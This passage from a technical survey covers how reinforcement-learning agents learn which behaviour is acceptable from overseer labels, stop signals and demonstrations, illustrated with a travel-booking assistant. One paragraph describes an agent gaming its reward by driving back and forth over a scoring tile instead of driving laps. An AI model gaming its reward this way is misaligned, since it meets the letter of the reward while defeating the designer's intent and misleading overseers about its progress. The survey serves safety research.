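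The algorithm can ignore unacceptable policies outside the fringe because of the policy improvement theorem. From any unacceptable policy, a series of single-state changes leads to an optimal policy without lowering the value. The constraints ensure that the optimal policy is acceptable, so the series must pass through the fringe. The original policy is therefore no better than some fringe policy, and every fringe policy is worse than every acceptable one. This saves a lot of computation, because with 20 states and three actions there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, but each has only 40 neighbours that differ from it in one state.

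The algorithm needs a model of the environment and a complete list of acceptable policies, so an overseer could not run it on a handful of labels. Abel and colleagues used it to train an agent in a small grid with a goal and a fire. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. An agent trained on the constructed reward quickly learned to follow one of them, while an agent trained on the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, learned slightly different behaviour.

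### How common are sets without a reward function?

Abel and colleagues also ran the test on random sets of policies, with 200 sets for each data point. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. In nearly all conditions, some sets had no reward function that expressed them. More sets met the range standard than the equal standard. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets grew larger and, most strikingly, as the policies within a set became less alike. The researchers caution that these trends may not hold in other environments.

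Under the equal standard, counting explains both trends. Suppose that every policy has some chance of visiting every state. An expressible set must then contain every policy that takes an optimal action in each state. With four states and three actions, each policy can be paired with 80 others, but only the 8 that differ from it in a single state form an expressible pair, so 10% of pairs are expressible. About 1 in 800 sets of three policies are expressible, and no sets of five are.

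These percentages are weak evidence of how often no reward function would fit a real overseer's verdicts, because overseers don't choose sets at random. For example, an overseer who rejects every policy that charges another person's card produces a set that is easy to express as a reward function.

### Labels on actions and labels on whole trips

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe exactly which sets of policies can be the optimal policies for some reward function. Each state must have one or more allowed actions, and the set must consist of all the policies that take only allowed actions. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others then works, because policies that take only allowed actions have a return of 0 and any policy with a chance of taking another action has a negative return. In the simplest case, where only one deterministic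 policy is acceptable, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) uses a similar reward of +1 for that policy's actions and −1 for all others.

Labels on single state-action pairs can therefore always be written as a reward function, as long as every state has at least one acceptable action. For the five travel options, the reward is 0 for A, B and C and −1 for D and E. This reproduces the labels, but an assistant that also receives other rewards might choose D or E if doing so gained it more than 1 from them, which is one reason to consider constraints instead of penalties.

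Abel and colleagues prove that the either-or task also has no reward function when the overseer labels whole trajectories, which here means both tickets together. Suppose a learner fits the noisy threshold model to many such labels, with equal numbers for each of the four possible trips, and assumes that a trip's value is the sum of a reward for each ticket. The best fit gives every trip the same value and a 50% chance of being accepted. More labels of the same kind won't improve it. Skalse and Abate point out that most reward-learning algorithms assume a Markov reward, so they can make this kind of error.

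Labelling one ticket at a time does not solve the problem if the overseer remembers the previous ticket and the learner does not. The overseer will then accept a first-class return on some trips and reject it on others. The learner may conclude that the overseer is inconsistent and that first class is close to the threshold, even though the overseer is following a precise rule.

Even labels on actions cannot express every requirement on behaviour. If several actions are optimal, any mixture of them is optimal too, so no Markov reward can make one particular mixture the only optimal one. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

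### The same task in different environments

A task may have a reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent begins by moving at random to one of two states, Left or Right. It should take action 1 in Left and action 2 in Right. In one environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, so an agent that behaves acceptably ends up staying in Left. A reward of 1 for Left and −1 for Right expresses the task there. If the actions have the opposite effects, the agent ends up staying in Right, and the rewards have to be swapped.

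The proof assumes that rewards depend only on the state. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on the action. This example is not one of them, because a reward of 0 for the acceptable action in each state and −1 for the other would work in both environments.

That solution relies on the same actions being acceptable in every environment. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. A reward function can express this in any single environment by penalising moves into states that have no way back. But those states differ between environments, so no single reward function expresses the instruction in all of them. Similarly, an overseer who wants the trip to remain cancellable might accept a ticket while the airline offers refunds and reject the same ticket once the airline stops offering them.

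### Using more than one reward

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that several rewards can express sets that a single reward cannot. Each policy has $d$ separate returns, and it counts as acceptable if every one of them reaches its own threshold:

$$V_i(\pi) \ge c_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, d$$

The voucher task needs two rewards. One gives 1 for each first-class ticket and has a threshold of 1. The other gives −1 for each first-class ticket and has a threshold of −1. Together they require exactly one first-class ticket.

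Miura also gives the exact conditions under which this works. Describe each policy by its list of expected visits $\rho_\pi$:

- Some number of rewards is enough if and only if no unacceptable policy's list is a weighted average of the acceptable policies' lists.
- A single reward with a threshold is enough if and only if no weighted average of the acceptable lists equals a weighted average of the unacceptable ones.

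In the voucher task, the average of 12 and 21 and the average of 11 and 22 are both half an economy ticket and half a first-class ticket on each flight, so one reward is not enough. But neither 11 nor 22 is an average of 12 and 21, so the task is possible with more rewards. The list for a deterministic policy is never an average of different lists, so rewards can express any division of deterministic policies unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have identical expected visits. This takes at most one reward per unacceptable policy, and may take far fewer.

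This guarantee does not extend to policies that choose at random. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin for each flight and books first class on heads. It books one first-class ticket on average, which is enough to reach both thresholds because they act only as soft constraints, but half of its trips have either no first-class ticket or two. An overseer would presumably reject this policy. Its expected visits are the average of those for 12 and 21, so by Miura's condition no number of rewards could exclude it without also excluding 12 or 21.

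Another way to use two rewards is to put one strictly before the other. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider someone who thinks an outcome is so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. A single reward with a finite penalty cannot express this, because a small enough chance of the penalty is worth taking for some gain. They prove that, under the other usual axioms, two rewards are necessary and sufficient. The agent first compares how likely each option is to avoid the bad outcome, and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. They acknowledge that goals which allow no trade-offs may be less common in practice. A strict order of priority also does not help with the voucher task, because the equation between the two pairs of policies holds for each reward separately.

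More expressive goals can also be harder to pursue. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective by which rankings of policies each can express. They suspect that the most expressive ones are generally intractable to optimise, and found that, among the rest, many can each express some rankings that others cannot. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) rate three kinds of goal as more expressive than a Markov reward: constrained goals, strictly prioritised goals and "satisficing" goals, which aim only for a good enough result. They list the computational advantages of satisficing goals as unknown.

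## How does an agent learn a boundary from explicit allowed and disallowed labels?

An agent can keep every boundary between acceptable and unacceptable that fits the labels, instead of picking one reward function or rule. It then takes an action only if all the boundaries allow it, and asks the overseer about cases where they differ. In the travel example, the rule behind the label on D could be a ban on unauthorised charges or a ban on first-class travel. Both allow A, B and C, so the assistant can book any of those. It should ask about D\* if the seat is in economy, because the two bans then differ. If they are the only candidates, one label on that case shows which is right.

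### Ten labels for one boundary

Suppose the overseer accepts any fare up to some limit between 0 and 1,024 euros. The assistant knows that a limit exists but not what it is. It always asks about the fare in the middle of the remaining range, so each answer halves the range. If the limit is 700.50 euros, the overseer accepts 512, rejects 768, accepts 640 and rejects 704. After ten labels, the assistant knows that the limit is between 700 and 701 euros. With randomly chosen fares, it would need about 2,000 labels to narrow the range to an average of one euro.

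The assistant may buy any ticket that costs no more than the highest fare accepted so far. After four labels that limit is 640 euros, so the assistant will wrongly refuse a fare of 690, but it will never buy a ticket that is too expensive. This works only because the assistant can ask about a fare without paying it. If it had to buy each ticket to get a label, four of the ten purchases would have been unacceptable.

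Numerical scores would make the search easier. If the overseer's approval fell in a straight line as the fare rose, a few scores would show roughly where it reached zero. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) uses a similar comparison to show why binary labels are harder to learn from. A learner can extrapolate even from noisy scores, but with binary labels it remains unsure about every case between the nearest accepted and rejected ones.

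Some boundaries take far more labels to find than a fare limit. If the overseer bans exactly one of 1,024 airlines, the agent usually learns only that the airline it asked about is allowed, so it may need 1,023 labels to find the banned one.

### Staying safe while learning

Bennett and colleagues extend the method to an agent that takes a sequence of actions in an environment it does not yet know. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that must not fall down the stairs or run over electrical cords. Its owner labels actions between episodes instead of watching every move, and can judge any action in a state the robot has already seen, including actions it did not take. The algorithm, called SABRE, works as follows:

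1. Find all the policies that every remaining boundary calls safe, and add one policy that the designer already knows to be safe.
2. Train a policy from this set to reach states where the remaining boundaries disagree about some action. The agent earns a reward for reaching such states, and none for the real task.
3. Run this policy for several episodes, then ask the labeller about every disputed action in the states it visited.
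4. Discard the boundaries that contradict the new labels, and repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
5. Return to step 1 with the larger set of safe policies. After as many rounds as there are steps in an episode, train on the real reward, still using only policies that every remaining boundary calls safe.

A simpler agent would pursue the real reward from the start and ask whenever it was unsure. Bennett and colleagues point out that this agent might take a long time to visit the disputed states and could need any number of labels. SABRE needs several rounds because some states can be reached only through actions whose safety is uncertain at first, and each round lets the agent look one step further ahead.

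The guarantee has two parts. The agent never takes an unsafe action, during training or afterwards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its final policy also earns within $\epsilon$ of the best safe policy's reward. Leaving out smaller logarithmic factors, the number of labels is at most on the order of

$$A \, H^2 \, d_\Pi \, d_\theta^2 \, d_{VC} \, \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} \, \log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

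where $A$ is the number of actions, $H$ is the length of an episode, and $d_\Pi$ measures the complexity of the environment. $d_{VC}$ is the largest number of cases that the candidate boundaries can label in every possible combination. It equals 1 for both the fare limit and the banned airline. The difference between those two problems shows up in $d_\theta$, which measures how much remains in dispute among boundaries that are nearly right. If every fare or airline is equally likely to come up, $d_\theta$ is 2 for the fare limit and 512 for the airline.

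The bound on labels grows only with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$, while the bound on episodes grows at least in proportion to $1/\epsilon$. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the label bound but multiplies the episode bound by at least ten. In a small simulated test with 7,000 episodes, SABRE came close to the best possible reward with no unsafe actions, and requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. A standard algorithm that ignored safety took many unsafe actions.

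The safety guarantee holds only if the labels contain no errors, the true boundary is among the candidates, and the agent knows a safe action in every state. For the vacuum cleaner, staying still might be safe. The travel assistant can't book nothing, because the overseer has labelled that unacceptable. It would need another safe action, such as handing the booking back to the colleague.

### When the agent may run out of safe actions

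Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, argue against assuming that a safe action always exists. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall has none. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, aims to keep the rest of the episode safe with high probability. Checking one step at a time is not enough even when safe actions remain. If each of 50 steps were independently safe with probability 99%, the whole episode would be safe only about 61% of the time.

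LoBiSaRL gives each action a safety score, which is a weighted sum of known features. A higher score means a higher probability that the action is safe. The agent learns the weights from labels, which may be noisy, and works out a cautious lower estimate $\ell(s_t,a_t)$ of the current score. It then subtracts $F_t$, the most that the score could fall by the end of the episode, and requires

$$\ell(s_t,a_t) - F_t \ge z$$

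where $z$ is the lowest score that counts as safe enough. To calculate $F_t$, Wachi and colleagues assume that similar situations have similar features, and that the agent knows a conservative policy which changes its situation only slowly, such as driving at a low constant speed. The further the agent plans to depart from this policy, the larger $F_t$ becomes.

In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where moves sometimes went in the wrong direction, LoBiSaRL took no unsafe actions and earned 76% of the reward of an agent that ignored safety. An agent that checked only the current step earned 86% but took 3.3 unsafe actions on average. The grid worlds were built to fit the scoring model that LoBiSaRL assumes, so the test does not show how LoBiSaRL performs when that model is wrong.

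An agent can also ask for help during the task. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) studies an agent that starts with no known safe policy and cannot undo its mistakes. When the agent meets an unfamiliar state, it asks a mentor, who shows what they would do there. The agent can reuse this answer in similar states. Plaut and colleagues prove that, over time, the agent's rate of questions and its average shortfall in reward relative to the mentor both approach zero.

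However, this may take a very long time. If $n$ numbers describe a state, the bound on the average shortfall after $T$ steps is proportional to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when $n = 1$, and about 4 million times as many when $n = 10$.

### Which step made the trip unacceptable?

An overseer can often judge a whole trajectory more easily than every step in it. But when an agent books a trip, an "unacceptable" label on the whole trajectory does not show whether the problem was the search, the payment or the choice of seat. Working out which steps caused a result is called credit assignment.

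Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, ask the evaluator to label segments of a trajectory, which may be as long as the whole episode. A segment is unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step, so the probability that it is safe is the product of its steps' probabilities:

$$P(\text{segment safe}) = \prod_t p(s_t,a_t)$$

Fitting this formula directly fails for long segments because the product becomes tiny and training becomes unstable. For example, a thousand steps that are each 99% likely to be safe give a product of about 0.00004. Chirra and colleagues instead copy the segment's label to every step in it and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a step is the share of that step's appearances that were in safe segments. The agent treats a step as a violation if this share is below one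 half.

Suppose the assistant begins every trip with a flight search and misuses a card on 70 of 100 labelled trips. The search appears in 70 rejected trips and 30 accepted ones, so the learner wrongly treats it as a violation. If the assistant had misused a card on only 30 trips, the learner would have treated the search as allowed. The learner always identifies the card misuse as a violation because that step never appears in an accepted trip. With error-free labels and enough data on every step, this method can therefore be too strict but never too lenient. Labelling shorter segments reduces the number of allowed steps mistaken for violations, but only labelling single steps is certain to eliminate these mistakes.

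To save labels, the algorithm shows the evaluator only trajectories with enough states unlike any the evaluator has already seen. It therefore asks for fewer labels as the agent's behaviour settles. In the researchers' comparison, this worked better than choosing trajectories at random or choosing those the classifier was least certain about.

Chirra and colleagues tested the algorithm in 11 simulated environments, using a script instead of a human evaluator. In seven of them, the agent performed at least about 80% as well as the best agent trained with the true costs. In one task, a simulated two-legged runner had to move quickly without exceeding a speed limit. Using labels on about 4,100 whole episodes, the agent earned 76% of the return of the agent trained with the true costs and exceeded the limit in 0.06% of steps.

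Whole-episode labels did not work in tasks with small obstacles, because the robot touched the obstacles so briefly that the learner could not tell which steps had caused the label. The script therefore had to label every step. In one task it labelled about 7,900 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, or nearly 8 million steps, more than any human overseer could label.

The researchers also used costs learned with a simple, easily controlled robot to train a four-legged robot on the same task, without collecting new labels. When the task was to circle without leaving a safe zone, the four-legged robot trained on the learned costs broke the rule in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when trained on the true costs. However, it earned about a quarter less reward with the learned costs.

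### Labels on the first part of a trajectory

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) drops Chirra and colleagues' assumptions that the agent knows how much total cost is allowed and that each step is safe or unsafe regardless of what came before. The overseer labels the trajectory up to certain checkpoints as acceptable or unacceptable. Once a trajectory becomes unacceptable, no later action can make it acceptable again. If the first 20 steps are acceptable but the first 40 are not, the violation occurred between steps 21 and 40.

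The learner estimates how much each step reduces the probability that the trajectory is still acceptable. For example, four steps might multiply this probability by 0.99, 0.98, 0.20 and 0.97, leaving a 19% chance that the trajectory is acceptable, mostly because of the third step. Each step's cost is the negative logarithm of its factor, which gives costs of 0.01, 0.02, 1.61 and 0.03. The agent can then use a standard algorithm for constrained decision processes. To make at least 90% of trajectories acceptable, it keeps the expected total cost below $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105.

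The estimator keeps a running summary of earlier steps, so it can give the same action different costs depending on what came before. In the voucher task from the previous section, it could penalize a first-class return ticket only when the outward ticket was also first class.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks, using a hidden cost limit of 25 to generate the labels. With 1,000 labelled trajectories per task, TraCeS kept the average cost below the limit on all 12, while a simpler method that also had to learn both the costs and the limit did so on two. With larger labelling budgets, TraCeS earned more reward than Chirra and colleagues' algorithm on six of the eight tasks where both were tested, and used fewer labelled trajectories on six, even though the older algorithm was given the limit.

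Labelling takes more work than these numbers suggest, because the overseer gives a verdict at each checkpoint. A 1,000-step trajectory with a checkpoint every 20 steps needs up to 50 verdicts. When the researchers used only one verdict at the end of each episode, the agent exceeded the limit on two of four tasks, even with 5,000 labelled trajectories. Choosing checkpoints by repeated halving could require far fewer verdicts. Once the overseer has rejected a 1,000-step trajectory, ten more verdicts are enough to find the exact step at which it became unacceptable.

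Low and colleagues also ran a test with a human annotator, who labelled whether the simulated runner fell over. After 100 labelled trajectories per run, the runner stayed upright in 67% of test episodes with TraCeS and 50% with Chirra and colleagues' algorithm. Each figure comes from only 30 episodes.

### Learning from stop signals

An earlier form of this feedback comes from a person who watches the agent and stops it when it seems to be heading for trouble. People often stop it before anything bad has happened, so the state in which they intervene may itself be harmless. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model the probability of a stop as

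$$P(\text{stop} \mid s,\pi) = 1 - \exp\!\Big(-\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big)$$

where $c$ is the danger of each future step, and larger values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe a more cautious person. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, a single hazard of cost 1 gives a 28% chance of a stop when it is five steps away and 55% when it is one step away. The learner uses the formula to infer which future states the person was worried about.

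The researchers asked 100 volunteers when they would stop a simulated robot in a series of videos. They report how the model's stopping times compared with the volunteers' for four of the videos. In three of these, the model stopped close to the typical human answer for at least one of several values of $\gamma$. This is fairly weak support, because no single value had to fit all the videos.

Stop signals also give less information than comparisons do about what the person values. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* treats a stop as a comparison between a trajectory and an earlier part of it, and proves that unrestricted comparisons between trajectories leave strictly less uncertainty about the reward than stops do.

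### Rare violations and noisy labels

Unacceptable examples may be so rare that the learner hardly sees any. If one action in 1,000 is unacceptable, a random sample of 1,000 labels has a 37% chance of containing none. A learner that then accepted everything would be right 99.9% of the time and still permit every violation. Learning from demonstrations is even harder because people usually show only acceptable behaviour. Asking about uncertain cases helps. Low and colleagues' agent broke the cost limit on two of the 12 tasks when they chose 1,000 trajectories at random, and on none when they chose the trajectories with the least certain cost estimates.

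Accuracy is also misleading because the two kinds of error may not be equally serious. If a false permission is 99 times as harmful as a false prohibition, the agent should act only when the probability that the action is unacceptable is below 1%, not 50%. But false prohibitions are harder to discover. Chirra and colleagues suggest that an agent that wrongly permits an action will take it and be corrected, while one that wrongly forbids it will avoid it and never find out. They saw agents that kept only recent labels become too cautious. An overseer can counter this by labelling some of the actions the agent refused, which requires no risky behaviour if the overseer can judge them in advance.

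If a method discards every boundary that conflicts with a label, a single wrong label can eliminate the true boundary. Asking about the same action repeatedly helps, but people are least consistent near the boundary. If the overseer accepts an action 60% of the time, it takes about 70 independent labels to establish with 95% confidence that the true rate is above one half. At 51%, it takes nearly 7,000. The agent may do better to avoid actions near the boundary, unless the most rewarding behaviour lies there.

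TraCeS does not discard boundaries in this way, but noisy labels still affect it. Low and colleagues reversed a random 20% of the labels on four tasks, and the agent exceeded the cost limit of 25 on three of them. Two of the costs were only slightly over, at about 26 and 27, but the third was 49. TraCeS also permits violations during training because the agent learns the boundary partly by crossing it.

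Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to prevent such violations even when the labels are noisy. Their agent starts from a policy that is known to be safe and estimates its safety margin, meaning how far its expected harmlessness is above the required level. To do this, several people judge whether each output is acceptable, and the algorithm converts the share who accept it into a distance from the threshold. The agent then maximises

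$$V_r(\pi) + \eta \sum_i \log m_i(\pi)$$

where $V_r$ is expected helpfulness, $m_i$ is the margin for constraint $i$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty for approaching a boundary. As a margin shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which pushes the agent back. The strength of this push is proportional to $1/m_i$, so errors matter most near the boundary. Overestimating the margin by 0.05 weakens the push by 9% if the true margin is 0.5, but by a third if it is 0.1. The algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the margin, and takes smaller steps when it may be close to the boundary.

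Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy used during training satisfies the constraints, including the slightly altered policies the algorithm tries while looking for improvements. The constraints apply to averages, though, so a policy that satisfies them may still produce some harmful outputs. The guarantee also requires many human judgements. For small errors, halving the allowed shortfall in reward multiplies the bound on the number of judgements by about 256. In their experiments, including one with a language model, the method satisfied the constraints with room to spare throughout training. A standard method repeatedly violated them but came closer to the best achievable reward.

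## How are constraints inferred when people only show acceptable behaviour?

Often nobody labels anything, and the learner only watches people do a task well. Each step they take works like an "acceptable" label, but there are no "unacceptable" labels. Suppose a human assistant has booked the colleague's trip 20 times and chosen the direct flight (A) every time. The learner then has 20 "acceptable" labels on A and no labels on the other four options. These records fit a rule that allows all five options just as well as a rule that allows only A.

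Inverse constraint learning infers constraints from the actions a demonstrator passes up. If an action would have brought more benefit than what the demonstrator did, but the demonstrator never took it, it was probably forbidden. In the travel example, first class on another person's card (D) has a benefit of 12 before any deduction for misusing the card, while the direct flight (A) has a benefit of 10. An assistant who cared only about these benefits would have booked D, so the learner infers that D was ruled out. It can't infer whether B, C or E are forbidden, because a good assistant would choose A over them even if they were allowed.

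### Why the learner needs to know the reward

The inference depends on knowing what the demonstrator stood to gain. If the learner assigned first class a value of only 9, the absence of D would give it no reason to infer that D was forbidden. The demonstrator must also be close to optimal. If the human assistant always booked the flight with a stop (B) out of loyalty to an airline, the learner would infer that both A and D were forbidden.

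If the learner doesn't know the reward, it cannot tell a constraint from a dislike. A human assistant who books A instead of D may be following a rule against unauthorised charges, or may simply subtract some amount $h$ for them. However often the assistant makes this choice, both explanations remain possible. If the assistant is subtracting $h$, the choice shows only that $12 - h < 10$, so $h$ is greater than 2. This is weaker than the overseer's label on D, which required $h$ to be greater than 8. An assistant who subtracts 5 would book D\*, the last seat that saves the sale, because it would still be worth 35, but an assistant who follows the rule would not.

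Liu and colleagues note that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and that algorithms in this field usually avoid the problem by assuming the learner observes the reward. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) defend this assumption by arguing that designers can often specify the main task quite easily, but find it hard to list everything the agent must not do.

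### Adding one prohibition at a time

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. They assume that people choose trajectories with higher reward exponentially more often, but never choose forbidden ones. If $C$ is the set of forbidden state-action pairs, an allowed trajectory $\xi$ has probability

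$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ allowed by } C} e^{\beta R(\xi')}$$

where $R(\xi)$ is its total reward and a larger $\beta$ means that the person maximises reward more reliably. Each new prohibition removes terms from $Z(C)$, which makes every remaining trajectory more probable. The best prohibition is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing anything a demonstrator did.

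The table applies this to the travel options with $\beta = 1$.

| Option | Benefit | Probability with no prohibition | Probability if D is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct flight | 10 | 11.8% | 94.6% |
| B, flight with a stop | 7 | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| C, slow train | 5 | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| D, first class on another's card | 12 | 87.5% | 0 |
| E, no booking | 0 | 0.0005% | 0.004% |

Forbidding D makes each booking of A eight times as probable. Forbidding B, C and E as well would raise the probability of A to 100%, so a learner that only maximised probability would always forbid everything it had not seen. Scobee and Sastry avoid this with a greedy search that adds one prohibition per round, choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. The search stops when the next prohibition would reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between predicted and observed behaviour by less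 than a set threshold. Forbidding D reduces the divergence by 2.08, and forbidding B as well would reduce it by only another 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the value Scobee and Sastry settled on, the algorithm forbids only D. With a threshold of 0.04, it would also forbid B.

The learned rule differs from the overseer's labels on E. Failing to book the trip is unacceptable, but it is so unattractive that its absence from the records gives almost no information about whether it is allowed. Scobee and Sastry saw the same thing in a simulated grid, where the algorithm found several true constraints from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because the agent had no reason to move that way. Such a gap does no harm while the agent pursues the same reward, but it may matter when the agent gets a new task.

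Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They estimated the reward from people crossing the same space before the obstacle was there, which is one practical way to separate reward from constraint. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and forbade three free ones. The algorithm requires every demonstration to respect the constraint, so if one person had stepped over a corner of the obstacle, it could not have forbidden that square.

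### Replacing the list with a neural network

The greedy search checks candidate prohibitions one by one and needs a model of how actions change the state. This is impractical for a robot whose joints can take any angle. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of prohibitions with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$, which outputs a number near 1 for allowed actions and near 0 for forbidden ones. Training alternates between two steps:

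1. Train an agent to earn as much reward as possible while avoiding what the network currently forbids.
2. Compare the agent's trajectories with the demonstrations, and adjust the network to give lower values to what only the agent does.

An extra term in the training objective pushes all outputs towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible while still explaining the demonstrations.

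In one illustration, an agent can reach its goal over either of two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion stands on it. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. The expert takes the slower one. This detour makes no sense under the simulator's reward, so the learner infers that it should avoid the lower bridge, though it doesn't learn why.

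Anwar and colleagues also tested a track on which an agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto a marked tile. The designer wanted it to drive laps, but the agent could earn more by moving back and forth over one tile. From demonstrations of normal laps, the method learned to forbid this. In this test and two with simulated robots, agents performed as well as the expert. An imitation method that was also given the reward did equally well, so these tests do not show that learning an explicit constraint was necessary.

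### Demonstrations from several tasks

Demonstrations of a single task cover only a small part of what is allowed. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) learn one constraint from experts who pursue different known rewards in the same environment, because some constraints hold across tasks. A kitchen robot, for example, should not break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. Similarly, a human assistant might book trip A for a colleague in a hurry, B for one on a tight budget and C for one who hates flying. The learner can then tell that B and C are allowed, but it still has a reason to forbid D, which the assistant did not book even though it would have suited the colleague in a hurry best.

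Kim and colleagues describe the learning process as a game. One player trains a policy $\pi_k$ for each task $k$, maximising that task's reward within the current constraint. The other player then picks a new cost function $c$ that penalises the learner's policies as much as possible relative to the experts' policies $\pi_k^E$:

$$\max_c \; \sum_{k} \big[ J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi_k^E, c) \big]$$

where $J(\pi,c)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. The game continues until the second player can no longer find a cost that separates the learner from the experts.

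One test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but this violated the constraint. The experts had been trained to obey the constraint and walked through walls only when that training failed. From one task, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then averaging them, or taking the strictest, also failed. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

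Recovering the constraint exactly requires much more. Kim and colleagues prove that a learner can do so from as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, as long as no policy is a mixture of the others and the constraint reduces every expert's reward. A grid of 100 cells with four actions would need 400 such policies. They consider this too demanding and prove a weaker guarantee instead. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, a learner that has seen enough tasks will on average be about as safe as the experts and get about as much reward. Halving the allowed error takes roughly four times as many tasks.

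This guarantee compares the learner with the experts, so it holds even if the experts are safe but not optimal. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the experts' actions, the learner no longer found the exact constraint, but its policy earned more reward than the experts and was just as safe.

### Learning without a known reward

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) infers constraints without relying on the rewards that demonstrators passed up. It assumes only that the demonstrators are safe and that every constraint limits the expected total of some weighted sum of known features. Suppose one human assistant's trips cost 600 euros and take 2 hours on average, and another's cost 200 euros and take 10 hours. An agent that picks one of their two policies with equal probability would average 400 euros and 6 hours.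 If both policies respect every limit, the agent does too, because any limit that holds for both policies also holds for their average.

The learner therefore allows every policy whose expected features are a weighted average of the demonstrators'. The expected features of these policies form the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. The learner would reject a policy that costs 300 euros and takes 5 hours, even though it looks like a bargain, because it is not an average of the two demonstrations and the learner does not know which quantities have limits or whether those limits are upper or lower.

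Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the hull is safe, even if the demonstrations were far from optimal. They also prove that no larger set would be guaranteed safe, because for any policy outside the hull, some combination of rewards and constraints would make all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe. If the demonstrators are optimal or nearly so, and their rewards come from the same distribution as the agent's future tasks, the agent can eventually do as well within the hull as in the whole of the true safe region. This is because optimal policies tend to lie at the corners of that region, and the learner eventually sees all the corners that are optimal for those tasks. With 10 constraints and 6 features, the number of corners can be on the order of 1,000.

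The assumption about expected totals matters. If the demonstrations were the two acceptable policies in the voucher task, the hull would also include the assistant that tosses a coin for each ticket, even though half of its trips are unacceptable.

In a simulated road junction, the method always produced safe driving, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward as well. With fewer, the optimiser sometimes found no policy within the hull, and the car stood still before the junction by default. Kim and colleagues object that an agent limited to mixtures of earlier behaviour cannot really generalise, and may do very badly on a new task. The method has this limit because it assumes nothing about the reward. An agent that knows the reward can tell whether the experts deliberately avoided an action or merely had no use for it.

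Another option is to learn the rewards and the constraint together. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, sort unlabelled trajectories into groups with similar preferences, estimate a reward for each group, and then add prohibitions with a greedy search like Scobee and Sastry's. In a small grid, they mixed ten trajectories from an agent that liked grass with ten from one that liked rocks. The algorithm correctly inferred that water was forbidden to both, but it also forbade several ordinary squares that neither agent had visited. The water result is not conclusive, because water was one of the terrains in the reward and a strong dislike of it would have explained the same paths.

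### Forbidding the point of no return

All these methods aim to recover what the demonstrators were avoiding. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that methods like Kim and colleagues' generally recover the set of states from which failure is inevitable, which is larger than the set of states where failure has already happened. Control engineers call the larger set the backward reachable tube of the failure set.

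Qadri and colleagues give the example of a driver who crosses a forest without hitting a tree. Suppose the road is too narrow to swerve and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. A careful driver is never 20 metres from a tree at that speed, even though the car has not hit anything yet. Drivers avoid this state as consistently as they avoid hitting the tree, so the learned constraint rules out both.

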